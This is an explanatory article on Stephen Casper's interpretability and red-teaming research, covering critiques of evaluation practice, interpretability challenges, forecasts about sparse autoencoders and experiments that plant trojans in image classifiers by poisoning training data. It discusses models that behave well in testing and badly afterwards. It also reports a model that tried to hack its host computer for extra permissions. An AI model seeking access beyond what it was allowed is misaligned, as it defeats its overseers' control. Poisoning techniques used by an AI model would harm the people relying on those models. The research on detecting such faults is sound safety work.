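# Stephen Casper's work on red-teaming and interpretability at MIT

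## Casper's research at MIT and his standard for useful interpretability

Stephen Casper is a computer scientist who studies how to find and fix faults in AI systems. He earned his doctorate at CSAIL, the computer science laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Much of his work there concerned interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Casper argued that interpretability tools should be judged only by what they help people do, especially when looking for faults that ordinary testing misses. He thought that, by this standard, the field had produced much less than its volume of papers suggested.

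According to SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025), a contributor page from a Singapore conference on AI, Casper belonged to MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group under Dylan Hadfield-Menell and had earlier worked at Harvard's Kreiman Lab and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He also did a research residency at the UK government's AI Security Institute. He finished his doctorate in 2026 and is now an assistant professor of public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School.

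That last post reflects a change of direction. In June 2026 Casper told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he entered the field in 2018 after reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and began with alignment and interpretability. Around 2022 and 2023 he came to think that the world lacked good governance more than it lacked technical tools. His thesis dealt with tampering attacks, in which a tester alters a model's weights or internal states to see whether it will behave harmfully. His later work, including *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), extends this to models that anyone can download and modify.

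By 2026 he had also come to oppose one branch of safety research, the work on making superintelligent systems pursue their creators' goals. He told Shapira he was fairly sure he would press a button to halt it. He argued that it prevents only the honest mistakes of careful developers, whereas he expects most harm to come from reckless or malicious people and from the companies and states that control powerful AI. He also argued that it gives companies a respectable reason to keep building. And he fears a version of Jevons paradox. More efficient steam engines burned less coal per mile but encouraged so much extra use that total coal consumption rose, and safer-seeming systems may similarly lead companies to deploy more of them, and more recklessly. He exempts research that removes dangerous abilities from models, which is the kind he does himself. Shapira, who like Casper wants AI development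 to slow down, objected that nobody will get a second try after a mistake with superintelligence, so alignment has to work the first time. Casper thinks there is more room for error than that. Shapira also complained that attacking alignment research muddles the public case for a pause. Casper argued that the Jevons effect is plausible but did not estimate its size, on which the argument depends.

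### Faults that a test set cannot show

Engineers usually judge a neural network by its score on a test set, a collection of examples kept out of training. The score is informative about inputs that resemble those examples, but it can be worthless for other inputs. Imagine two image classifiers that behave identically, except that the second labels every photograph containing a green paper clip as a dog. If no test photograph contains a green paper clip, both networks give the same answers, so their scores and any other statistics computed from those answers will be identical.

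Even a bigger test set can miss a rare fault. If the paper clip appears in one photograph per million, a test set of 10,000 photographs has about a 1% chance of containing even one, and a single extra error would lower the score by only a hundredth of a percentage point. A network can sometimes even score well because of its fault. If dogs in both the training and test photographs mostly sit on grass, a network that has learned to recognise grass will score well. Casper made this last point, about biases that standard tests reinforce, in a May 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP.

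When somebody has planted a fault like the one involving the paper clip, security researchers call the fault a trojan and the clip its trigger. An attacker can plant a trojan by adding mislabelled pictures to the training data, which is plausible when developers train models on data from the internet. Casper is interested in trojans mainly as stand-ins for faults that arise by themselves and stay hidden until some rare input sets them off. These include the fault that most worries many AI safety researchers, where a model behaves well during testing and badly afterwards.

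One response is red-teaming, which means deliberately searching for inputs that make a model fail so that its developers can fix it. A red team needs some idea of where to look, because the number of possible inputs is enormous. Casper described an extreme case to Filan, which he credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In it, a model does not misbehave until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number chosen because it is so hard to factor. Anyone who can see only the model's inputs and outputs would have to factor the number to find the trigger.

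Another approach is to use interpretability tools, which are methods that help a person understand how a network produces its outputs. The most ambitious kind, mechanistic interpretability, tries to recover the steps of the computation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah compares this to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, where the network's parameters are the unreadable machine code and the researcher wants something closer to the source. Someone who could do this to Christiano's model might find the part that checks for the factors without knowing the factors. But success isn't guaranteed. Elsewhere in his interview with Casper, Filan mentioned a result he had heard from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that in the worst case an attacker can hide a trojan in a two-layer network so well that detecting it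 amounts to solving a hard problem in graph theory, even for someone who can read every weight.

### How researchers were judging their tools

In 2022 it was hard to say whether existing tools could find such faults, because few researchers had checked. That year, Casper and three co-authors surveyed more than 300 works in *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022). The survey covers methods for studying a network's weights, neurons, groups of neurons or internal representations of data, and it harshly criticizes how the field evaluated them.

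The most basic complaint was that researchers mistook hypotheses for conclusions. Suppose a tool produces a picture that strongly excites one neuron, and the researcher sees wheels in it. Räuker and colleagues consider it the weakest form of evaluation to conclude from the picture alone that the neuron detects wheels. Checking that the neuron responds more to images with wheels than to images without them is somewhat better. The best test is to use the claim, for instance to design an input that fools the network, or to edit the network and get the predicted change. The distinction matters in practice because some plausible explanations cited in the survey failed simple sanity checks, and researchers easily found counterexamples to others.

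Papers also tended to cherry-pick a method's best cases, often on toy models, and some methods turned out to work well on only a fraction of examples. Räuker and colleagues argued that this practice exaggerates what methods can do and also steers the field towards methods suited to simple mechanisms, leaving complicated ones unexplained. They wanted researchers to test their methods on neurons or subtasks chosen at random or for their difficulty, and to report the failures. They also noted that interpretability had no widely accepted benchmark comparable to the ImageNet contest, which had driven progress in image recognition. One remedy they favoured was to plant flaws in a network and test whether a tool helps people find them, which Casper went on to do with trojans.

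Räuker and colleagues argued from citations and examples, and did not count how many of their 300 works committed each fault. Zachary Lipton, Tim Miller and Cynthia Rudin, among others, had published similar criticisms in the preceding years. As a further check, Casper later searched the papers accepted at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, the largest in AI, for "interpretability" in the title and found four. In his judgment, none tested its method in a way that would persuade an engineer. One team had simply declared its heat maps obviously better than its rivals'. Another had worked out a logical language for describing models, and Casper conceded that this team had never set out to build a tool. Four papers are a small sample, but the search rule at least kept him from hand-picking examples.

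### The engineer's standard

Casper developed these complaints into a programme in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of twelve posts on web forums for AI safety researchers. The first, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*, appeared on 9 February 2023. It pointed out that a database of interpretability papers had reached 5,199 entries, yet engineers working on real systems hardly used the tools. Casper accepted that exploratory work is necessary, but he considered AI safety fundamentally an engineering problem and thought so much research should by then have produced more of what engineers wanted.

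The second post, *EIS II*, makes its case with a parable. In 2015 users discovered that a Google image system was labelling Black people as gorillas. Casper imagines two researchers tackling the problem. Alice, a gifted mechanistic interpretability researcher, traces the neurons and weights that seem to be responsible and publishes a detailed hypothesis with five kinds of evidence. When a colleague edits the model as her hypothesis suggests, the model begins to label gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks through the training data, notices how few Black people it contains and asks for a more representative set. Retraining then mostly fixes the problem.

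Casper concludes that engineers should judge all methods by the same standard. Alice's work is cleverer and easier to publish, but the task was to fix the classifier, and Bob did that better. Interpretability therefore has no special standing. A test score, a remark about bias in the data and a diagram of the network's inner workings are all information about a model, and an engineer should value each by how much it helps. Casper took part of this view from the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who had argued that treating interpretability as the goal narrows the search for solutions to the actual problem.

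A parable can show that such an outcome is possible but not how often it happens, and Casper wrote the ending himself. One reader pointed out that, as of 2018, Google's actual remedy was to stop the system from labelling anything a gorilla. That was cruder than either Alice's or Bob's solution, and arguably it supports Casper's point about simple methods better than his story does.

What would count as helping? Casper names three things that a good interpretation might let someone do:

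- predict how the model will behave on new kinds of input, such as those that set off a trojan;
- change the model's behaviour by editing it;
- throw the model away and use a simpler program that does the same job.

A made-up example shows how they differ. A fruit packer uses a neural network to sort photographs of apples into sound and bruised. A researcher studies the network and hypothesizes that it measures how much of the apple's surface is brown and rejects any apple above a certain share. If that is right, the network should reject a perfect apple with a brown paper sticker on it, even though no apple in the training photographs had one. The researcher photographs a hundred stickered apples and the network rejects nearly all of them, so the prediction was correct and has exposed a fault. Next, the researcher finds the units that respond to the stickers' sharp edges and rewires them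 to cancel the brown signal. If the network now accepts the stickered apples and still rejects the bruised ones, the interpretation has guided a successful edit. Finally, the researcher writes a ten-line program that measures brown area and ignores anything with a straight edge. If the program agrees with the repaired network on thousands of new photographs, the packer can use it instead of the network.

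Casper also wants tools to be competitive, so passing is not enough. If a colleague could have found the sticker problem in an afternoon with a roll of stickers and a camera, the interpretability tool has to do better than that.

Casper's standard is best read as one for people who want to find and repair faults, and it leaves out other reasons to interpret networks. Räuker and colleagues had listed others, including deciding who is responsible when a system does harm and learning new facts about the world from a model that outperforms people. An explanation could help a court or a biologist without helping anyone debug a network. Casper acknowledged the legal uses when he spoke to Filan, but said they are not what he has in mind as a safety engineer.

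### The case for basic science

Much useful science had no application when people first did it, and a rule that rewards only present usefulness might have stopped it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in August 2023 that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. He was replying to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, by another critic, Charbel-Raphaël (2023). A reader of *EIS II* gave the example of early electric cars, which were worse than petrol cars in every respect except promise, and which people were right to judge leniently for a while.

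Casper told Filan why he wanted more interpretability research aimed at applications. Powerful AI may arrive soon, which would leave little time for basic research to mature. Most interpretability work in the AI safety community already aimed at basic understanding, so more applied work would bring the field closer to a sensible mixture. Researchers working on practical tasks can also tell whether they are making progress, whereas those who are only exploring may not find out for years. He doubted that theory would be enough, since deep learning had mostly advanced by experiment. He said people had been making the same promises for interpretability since about 2017, without any remarkable progress of that kind.

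The point about feedback is the hardest to dismiss, because it holds no matter how soon powerful AI arrives. The argument from the field's track record is weaker, because six years is not long for a basic science. Potts (2025) reported in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that by August 2025 the number of success stories was rising fast, though researchers in the field still met with scepticism and dismissal.

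In a comment on Casper's first post, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research suggested a more useful distinction. He wrote that a lack of practical tools is not a concern if researchers have a clear, well-argued plan in which today's work supplies something a later tool will need. He found it more worrying if they merely feel that this sort of work must help somehow, an attitude he thought was very common. Casper found the first possibility plausible but knew of no plan that anyone had spelled out. Other commenters proposed Anthropic's work on superposition as a candidate. Superposition is the way networks seem to pack more features into a layer than it has neurons. The commenters argued that nobody will be able to trace the computations of a real language model until someone can untangle those features.

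## The critique of mechanistic interpretability and two challenges to it

AI safety researchers had invested heavily in mechanistic interpretability, and Casper criticised their approach in the middle of his sequence. His fifth post argued that they had isolated themselves from the rest of machine learning. Their work on superposition, for example, overlapped with older research on much the same problem under the name "disentanglement". He also thought they underestimated how hard the task was. Explaining a network as a program requires writing a program that does what the network does, and computer scientists have long struggled to automate such work.

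In the sixth post, Casper made four complaints about a line of papers that began with Olah's studies of image networks. He thought at least one of them applied to every paper on his list.

### Four complaints and the replies to them

The first criticism is cherry-picking. In a 2017 article, Olah and colleagues popularised feature visualization, which adjusts the pixels of an image until a chosen neuron responds strongly to it. The pictures on the article's cover are striking and easy to describe. Casper, who often used the method, compared them with randomly chosen pictures from an online library and found the typical ones much less clear. The article also presents a neuron whose pictures seem to show cats, foxes and car hoods, though Casper thought the hoods looked more like pool tables. It supports this reading with photographs that activate the same neuron, and Casper asked why anyone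 should not simply use the photographs. In a 2020 study by Borowski and colleagues, people predicted a neuron's responses better from photographs than from synthesized images.

One reader replied that the 2017 article had already answered this. Two neurons may respond to similar photographs because of different features, and the synthesized images can show what those features are. Casper accepted that the images add something to the photographs, but he still wanted a test on a practical task.

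Casper also complained that researchers studied toy models doing toy tasks, such as detecting curves, and rarely explained why they had chosen those tasks. They might have tried several and reported the one that worked. People also already understood the tasks, so the mechanisms were easy to guess. Developers use neural networks for problems that nobody can solve with a simple program, so Casper expected dangerous faults to have more complicated causes. A reader who commented on his later post, *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (June 2023), defended toy problems as cheap and accessible. The reader said they let researchers study one difficulty at a time and improve an immature method before anyone spends serious money on it. That is a good argument for having toy problems, but Casper objected mostly to how much of the field they took up.

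He also objected that experts were coming up with the explanations by hand, which might never work for large networks. He argued that automating this step was the only kind of mechanistic work the AI safety community should prioritise for now. A reader thought full automation was too strict a requirement, because people can go on contributing as long as their work grows very slowly with the size of the network, for instance with its logarithm. A network a thousand times bigger would then need only a fixed amount of extra labour. The reader's condition is more reasonable, but nobody had yet met it.

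Finally, Casper wrote that the field had produced no tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives. The closest attempt he found was by Wang and colleagues, who in 2022 located the parts of a small language model that identify which person in a sentence is the indirect object. Disabling those parts harmed the model's performance, but they did not fully explain it. Casper warned against reading too much into such discoveries, because other researchers had shown that deleting the right weights from a network can leave a subnetwork that performs a task. A subnetwork that performs a task in isolation is therefore weak evidence of how the whole network performs it.

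He praised Wang and colleagues' tests, and he thought two other teams had left little room for doubt about how their networks worked. He accepted exploratory research as long as researchers could explain how it might lead to something practical. He was more doubtful about verification, which aims to prove that a model will never do some harmful thing. Changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, can make a network behave in completely unexpected ways, and a proof would have to cover every such change.

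### A secret rule for images

In his seventh post, Casper set a contest based on the complaint about hand-picked tasks. He invented two secret rules for labelling data, trained a small network on each and published the networks. To win, entrants had to recover the rule and explain, with evidence, how the network applied it. Casper and Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, offered to donate $1,500 to charity as the prize.

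One network sorted MNIST images, small grey pictures of handwritten digits, into two classes of roughly equal size. It agreed with the secret rule on 95.58% of test images. Casper supplied one image, a handwritten 1, as a hint.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn attempted both challenges at a hackathon. They started at the end of the image network, where 200 neurons feed two outputs, one for each class, and the larger output determines the prediction. Only the difference between the outputs matters, so they calculated how much each neuron raises or lowers it. Every neuron with a significant effect pushed the prediction towards class 1, which suggested that class 0 was the default.

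Heimersheim and Hobbhahn next plotted the activity of the 200 neurons in two dimensions using principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. The points formed a V, with class 0 images at the corner and class 1 images along the two arms. Feature visualizations showed mostly two kinds of neuron, one responding to a rough 1 and the other to its photographic negative, and each kind corresponded to one arm. When they plotted Casper's hint, it landed at the far end of one arm. The image furthest along the other arm was an ordinary 0, which didn't help them, but an inverted copy of the hint matched that arm perfectly.

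After some trial and error they had a formula. Let *x*ᵢ be the brightness of pixel *i* in an image and *c*ᵢ its brightness in the hint, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The score

*s* = Σ *x*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − ½)

is high for images that resemble the hint and low for images that resemble its negative. The formula assigns class 0 if *s* falls within a middle band and class 1 otherwise, and it matched 96.2% of the network's answers.

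Casper had in fact used the total absolute difference between the two images, Σ|*x*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|, with small and large totals in class 1 and intermediate ones in class 0. This is almost the same rule, because wherever a pixel of the hint is fully black or white, |*x*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ| equals *c*ᵢ − 2*x*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − ½), and summing this over the image gives a constant minus 2*s*. The two rules differ only because of the grey pixels at the edges of the pen stroke.

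A formula can match a network's answers without describing how the network works, so Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also changed the activity of its neurons. They had identified 48 detectors of the 1, 31 detectors of the negative and 121 neurons that did nothing. Setting detectors to zero gave confusing results because the resting level of the negative detectors was below zero. Holding detectors at their lowest observed level worked. When the 31 negative detectors were held down, performance fell to chance on images resembling the negative and barely changed on the others. Holding down the 48 detectors of the 1 had the reverse effect. They then used causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces each neuron's activity with its activity on a different image, chosen so that the swap should not change the network's answer if the explanation is right. Between 93% and 94% of the answers stayed the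 same.

Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. He regretted the hint, which had let another person find the rule by playing with the model, without any mechanistic analysis. He was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it. They might have, but the hint gave them the image their formula depends on.

### A secret rule for numbers

The other network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network used in language models. It took two whole numbers from 0 to 112, *x* and *y*, and output 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 possible pairs and reported 97.27% accuracy on the rest. He had assumed its accuracy on the training half was perfect, but a reader who measured both halves got 99.7% on the training half and 97.5% on the rest.

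Nanda and colleagues had previously studied a similar transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, and found that it used an elegant trigonometric method. Casper reused much of Nanda's code but made his own rule deliberately awkward. It starts with a score of zero and then:

- adds 3 if *x*² < 200√*y*;
- subtracts 2 if *y*² < 600√*x*;
- rounds *x*^1.5 down, takes the remainder after division by 8, adds that and subtracts 5;
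- adds 5.5 if *y* < 133 − *x* and the score is now below −3.

The label is 0 if the final score is negative and 1 otherwise. The pair (30, 40) scores 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 and gets the label 1. The pair (30, 20) narrowly fails the first condition, scores −3 and gets the label 0.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that they could largely ignore attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much it draws on each earlier input. When they fixed attention at its average values, the network still gave its usual answer 92.9% of the time. Its internal state was then the sum of one contribution from *x* and one from *y*, which made the problem much simpler. Two directions in that state were enough to separate the classes. The remaining layer did little more than check whether the state lay far enough along both directions, in which case the network answered 1.

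The explanation therefore reduces to four lists of numbers, which score each value of *x* and *y* in the two directions. Adding the scores and comparing the totals with two thresholds reproduces 91.5% of the full network's answers. About 94% survived under causal scrubbing.

Nothing in the lists looks like Casper's formula. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had mostly memorised the training pairs in compressed form and filled the gaps using neighbouring pairs. Nobody could recover the rule from the weights because the network had never learned it. They did not consider this a failure, since they wanted to know what the network was doing and did not expect the rule to improve their predictions.

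Casper declared the challenge solved, "just with an asterisk". He thought the solution left little room for improvement, but he found its implications discouraging. Researchers who study hand-picked tasks may come to expect a tidy program inside every network. If networks mostly interpolate between examples, there may be no such program to find. Even an excellent account of how a network works might then give people none of the insight into its subject matter that some researchers hope to gain from interpretability. He also wanted to know why the transformer made mistakes only near the curved boundaries between the two labels, even though it had learned a pattern of irregular stripes very well.

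A later analysis, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, offers a likely answer. It finds that a simple readout can recover *x* from the network's internal state every time, but *y* only 78% of the time. The stripes depend only on *x*, while placing a curved boundary correctly also requires *y*. The analysis also disputes the view that the network has no coherent algorithm. In its account, the network treats each value of *x* as a row and gives the row a simple pattern, such as 0s followed by 1s, with up to two crossover points. The sum of four of the 1,024 neurons in the final processing layer matches 98.7% of the network's answers. Attention also matters more than the original solvers thought, since leaving two of the eight attention heads unfrozen raises agreement from 92.9% to 98.9%.

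The author had not independently validated this mechanism. Even if it is right, the qualification still applies, because a list of rows with their crossover points is close to a lookup table, and someone could compile it without guessing Casper's formula.

The two solutions weaken the charge that mechanistic analysis works only on tasks its practitioners choose. A critic chose these tasks, he expected them to take longer to solve, and several other people who tried them got stuck. But the networks were tiny, and only 79 neurons in the image network's key layer did anything. Each solution took two fairly experienced researchers about 24 working hours, plus further days for testing and writing up. No one showed that the method was competitive, and someone had also found the image rule without mechanistic analysis.

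### Casper's forecasts about sparse autoencoders

Much of the field's attention then moved to sparse autoencoders, which researchers could train on much larger models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a model's internal activity into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and can reconstruct the original activity from that list. Researchers hope that each entry in the list, called a feature, stands for one concept. Sparse autoencoders would also reduce the labour Casper complained about, because training finds the features and people only have to interpret them.

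On 5 May 2024 Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on the method, which appeared on 21 May. *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a question on the prediction site Manifold, preserves his wording. In simplified form, they were:

| What the paper would contain | Casper's probability | Happened? |
|---|---|---|
| People judging by eye whether features make sense | 99% | Yes |
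| Changing behaviour by turning hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fixing a harmful behaviour that the autoencoder's training data represented | 25% | No |
| Fine-tuning through features that beats standard methods | 20% | No |
| Using the autoencoder to strip out unforeseen abilities | 20% | No |
| Using the autoencoder to detect anomalies | 15% | No |
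| Adversarial training on the features | 10% | No |
| Fixing a new fault that the training data did not represent | 5% | No |
| Making arbitrary edits that nobody had hand-picked | 5% | No |

Casper concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations, scoring it at −0.74. He began to worry that "safety washing" explained Anthropic's interpretability work better than practical safety did. The score is weak support for that worry. His scoring rule amounts to subtracting the number of successes he expected, 3.74, from the number that occurred. If the seven unlikely results were independent, his own probabilities imply about a one-in-three chance that none of them would appear.

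His better argument was that Anthropic had chosen which features to demonstrate and had not compared its edits with other ways of changing a model's behaviour. Some readers thought he was too harsh, since learning whether the method worked on a large model at all was important. Others objected when he linked Anthropic's publicity to a venture capital firm's claim that AI models were no longer black boxes. Olah had said publicly that many challenges remained. Casper thought the objection was basically fair but still believed that sweeping claims in Anthropic's papers contributed to such misunderstandings.

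By October 2024 he was more hopeful and thought interpretability had just begun to be useful for engineering. His best example was a 2023 study in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to expert players. He also gave a 60% chance that the next sparse autoencoder paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would find and fix a harmful behaviour as well as rival methods could. Rohin Shah of DeepMind pointed out that a forecast about the "next paper" depends heavily on how a team divides up its results, and recommended setting a date instead.

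Casper kept his standard but changed his mind about how close the field was to meeting it. He wondered whether he should have worried less about mechanistic interpretability failing and more about what companies would do with it if it succeeded, since the same tools might make models more capable. On 17 March 2025, he added a fifteenth post, "A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability". His next post, six days later, was about AI safety as a problem for institutions.

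### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

By then Casper was working with people he had criticised. He, Heimersheim and Nanda all co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). In July 2025 Nanda told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he no longer expected to reverse-engineer AI models completely, and now saw mechanistic interpretability as one useful tool among many. He described this as moving from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

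Nanda explained part of the reason in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His team had begun to judge its methods on measurable tasks, much as Casper had urged. Sparse autoencoders did well when researchers did not know what was going on in a model and needed ideas, but much simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Casper had called generating hypotheses the hard part of mechanistic interpretability, so this result is more favorable to sparse autoencoders than it may sound.

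Other problems were harder to explain away. According to *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, different teams that mapped the same model got different features, and features that had looked precise turned out to be vague. For example, a feature that supposedly meant "God" might respond to anything awe-inspiring, or to text with no apparent connection to religion.

The same overview describes how Anthropic nevertheless used sparse autoencoders to examine its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to gain extra permissions, and the features active at those moments included ones for security risks and unsafe code. Blocking these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because it relied on them to recognise what it should not do. Anyone who had only named the features would have wrongly concluded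 that blocking them would help. Casper wanted researchers to test interpretations by acting on them to avoid such mistakes. Anthropic's researchers remain committed to sparse autoencoders, which the company's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) call "a valuable tool".

Calls for stricter tests have outlasted the arguments over particular methods. Lee and six co-authors argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that claims about a model's workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Researchers still disagree about how much they should try to understand. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* contrasts Nanda's "pragmatic" approach, which starts from measurable safety tasks, with the "ambitious" one defended by Leo Gao, which aims at a full understanding of networks from the bottom up, and argues that both miss something. The result on Casper's transformer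 counts less against the ambitious approach than his asterisk suggests. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn failed to recover the rule behind the data, but they explained most of what the network was doing, and the network is what a safety researcher needs to understand. Nobody yet knows whether the same can be done for a model billions of times larger.

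## Testing interpretability tools on planted faults

Nobody has a list of the hidden faults in a real neural network, so nobody can say what share of them a tool has missed. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by planting twelve trojans in an image classifier, each linking a known trigger to a wrong answer they had chosen. They then showed people pictures that interpretability tools had produced and asked them to pick out the trigger. They judged how much the pictures revealed by how often people chose correctly.

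### Twelve trojans

The classifier was a ResNet-50, a widely used network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. The team tampered with a small fraction of the training photographs, then trained the network for two more passes through the collection.

For the patch trojans, the team pasted a small picture, such as a smiley face, into one photograph in 3,000 and changed the label. They placed the patch at random, altered its colours, added noise and blurred its edges so that the network could not simply learn to spot a pasted square. For the style trojans, they used software to redraw one photograph in 3,000 in a texture such as elephant skin. The natural feature trojans required no change to the pictures. The team used an object detector to find photographs that already contained the trigger, and relabelled about one photograph in 1,500.

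| Type | Trigger, wrong answer and how often the trojan worked |
|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley face → bullfrog (95.8%); clownfish → albatross (93.3%); green star on a wallet → orangutan (98.0%); strawberry on a red wolf → goose (92.0%) |
| Style | Jaguar → vizsla, a breed of dog (98.1%); elephant skin → ice cream (100%); jellybeans on a piggy bank → ruler (96.0%); wood grain on a ladle → capuchin monkey (82.0%) |
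| Natural feature | Fork → cicada (30.8%); apple → bucket (38.7%); sandwich → cellphone (37.2%); donut → spoonbill (42.8%) |

Half of the patch and style trojans work on only one class of photograph each. To teach the network to respond to a green star only when it appears on a wallet, the team also pasted stars into photographs of other things without changing their labels. The tampering lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.9 percentage points.

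The fork trojan shows how the test worked. The team took roughly 850 pictures containing forks from ImageNet's approximately 1.28 million training photographs and relabelled them as cicadas. After extra training on the altered data, the network answered "cicada" for 30.8% of new photographs containing a fork. The team then used each tool to construct 100 pictures meant to push the network towards "cicada", and kept the ten that scored best on the tool's own objective. Survey participants looked at those ten and chose from eight words. One was "fork", and the others named things of similar colour or meaning.

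### Tools that saw the trigger

Before the survey, the team tested feature attribution methods, a more popular family of tools that mark which parts of a given image influenced the network's answer. These tools need an image that contains the trigger, which is a serious drawback here, because somebody who already has such images can look at how the network handles them. Casper and colleagues gave 16 attribution tools such images anyway, by pasting patch triggers into 100 photographs. They had each tool map the influence of every pixel, then calculated the correlation between the map and the true location of the patch. For comparison they used an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using the network.

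Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector on both the ResNet-50 and a second network, a VGG-19. Occlusion covers one part of the image after another and records how much the network's answer changes. Five other tools did modestly better than the edge detector on average.

The test probably overrates occlusion, which works well on compact square triggers but poorly on very small features, very large ones and sets of several features. It may also underrate some of the other tools. A map that highlighted only the eyes of the smiley face would correlate poorly with the whole patch, even though it would lead a person to the right place. But most of these tools did little or no better than a method that would draw the same map for any network, even though they were given images that contained the trigger.

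### Tools that had to construct the trigger

Feature synthesis tools need no example of the fault, because they construct new inputs that cause a chosen answer. The team tested nine. TABOR, from computer security research, tries to reconstruct a trojan's trigger directly. Four were versions of feature visualization, which differed in how they produced the image and whether they targeted the output for the wrong answer or ten neurons inside the network. Another optimised the pixels of a patch until pasting it into a photograph changed the answer. The remaining three, all from Casper's own research, were robust feature-level adversaries, a variant of them that retrains an image generator, and a search method called SNAFUE.

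The survey went to 1,000 people in ten separate groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one tool, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine. Everyone answered one question for each trojan, plus an attention check.

Random guessing would give 12.5%, and no tool raised people's average score above 50%. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, a score of 50% would mean that about 43% had recognised it. Casper's three methods and one version of feature visualization did best, while TABOR and two other versions of feature visualization did worst. No tool worked on the style trojans. The group that saw everything did slightly better than any other, but the difference was not statistically significant. The standard error of each result is at most 5 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 14 points between two tools on the same trojan could be due to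 chance.

Pictures of inner neurons helped people less than pictures of the output for the wrong answer. The team attributes this to networks usually recognising a trigger through many neurons at once, and to the visualised neurons also responding to irrelevant things. This suggests that inspecting neurons one at a time may be an unreliable way to find faults.

### How the leading methods work

An optimiser that can change pixels freely will usually fool a network with something that looks like static, which teaches a person nothing. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, avoided this by working through an image generator, a network that turns lists of numbers into realistic pictures. Their method adjusts the generator's internal activity, pastes the resulting patch into a random photograph at a random place, and checks how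 close the classifier is to giving the target answer. It then adjusts the activity again and repeats. In symbols, it looks for the change δ to the generator's activity that minimises

E[−log *p*(target | *x*, δ)] + *R*(δ)

where *x* is a photograph, *p* is the classifier's confidence in the target answer once the patch is in place, and E is the average over photographs, positions and distortions such as resizing. The penalty *R* discourages fine, noisy patterns. It can also reward patches that look realistic and resemble something definite other than the target. Averaging forces the method to find something that fools the classifier in many settings, and the generator tends to draw it as shapes that people can describe.

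The method produced coloured circles when the team used it to make a classifier mistake bees for flies. They guessed that the classifier took a bee with coloured balls to be a fly, and tested this by pasting a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confidence that the photograph showed a bee to 97% confidence that it showed a fly. Casper's survey of the field had called for this sort of test. But a person had to choose the objects, with up to ten attempts for most attacks, and for each attack the paper shows the six photographs out of 50 on which pasting worked best. Casper has criticised other researchers for displaying their best cases, and he and his colleagues called their own evaluation a proof of concept.

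SNAFUE automates the choice of object. As Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) explain in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, it has four steps:

1. Make ten synthetic patches with the method above.
2. Run them through the classifier, along with roughly a quarter of a million natural images, and record the activity in the network's second-to-last layer.
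3. Select the 300 natural images whose activity most resembles that of a synthetic patch, leaving out any for which the target is among the classifier's top ten guesses.
4. Paste these into 50 photographs and keep the ten that most increase the classifier's confidence in the target.

Without human help, SNAFUE reproduced all nine successful attacks of this kind that the team knew of on ImageNet classifiers. It also found new ones, such as a cat that makes an envelope look like a carton.

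In 5,000 SNAFUE attacks between classes that the network already tended to confuse, 6.9% of the selected images fooled it on at least half of the photographs. In a control experiment, the patches were pieces of photographs of the target class, and 10.4% succeeded. The control had an advantage, because a patch that shows a goose is real evidence for the label "goose". SNAFUE's images worked two-thirds as often without that advantage, which is respectable. Arbitrary images that had passed through the same final screening would be a better control for measuring the value of the search.

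The method was much weaker between unrelated classes. When Casper and colleagues tried to make the network mistake clothing for vehicles and road signs, one image in 1,000 succeeded on at least half of the photographs. SNAFUE can also miss a trigger that is in the collection it searches. When the team added the four real patch triggers to the natural images, only two were among the final ten.

### How far to trust the scores

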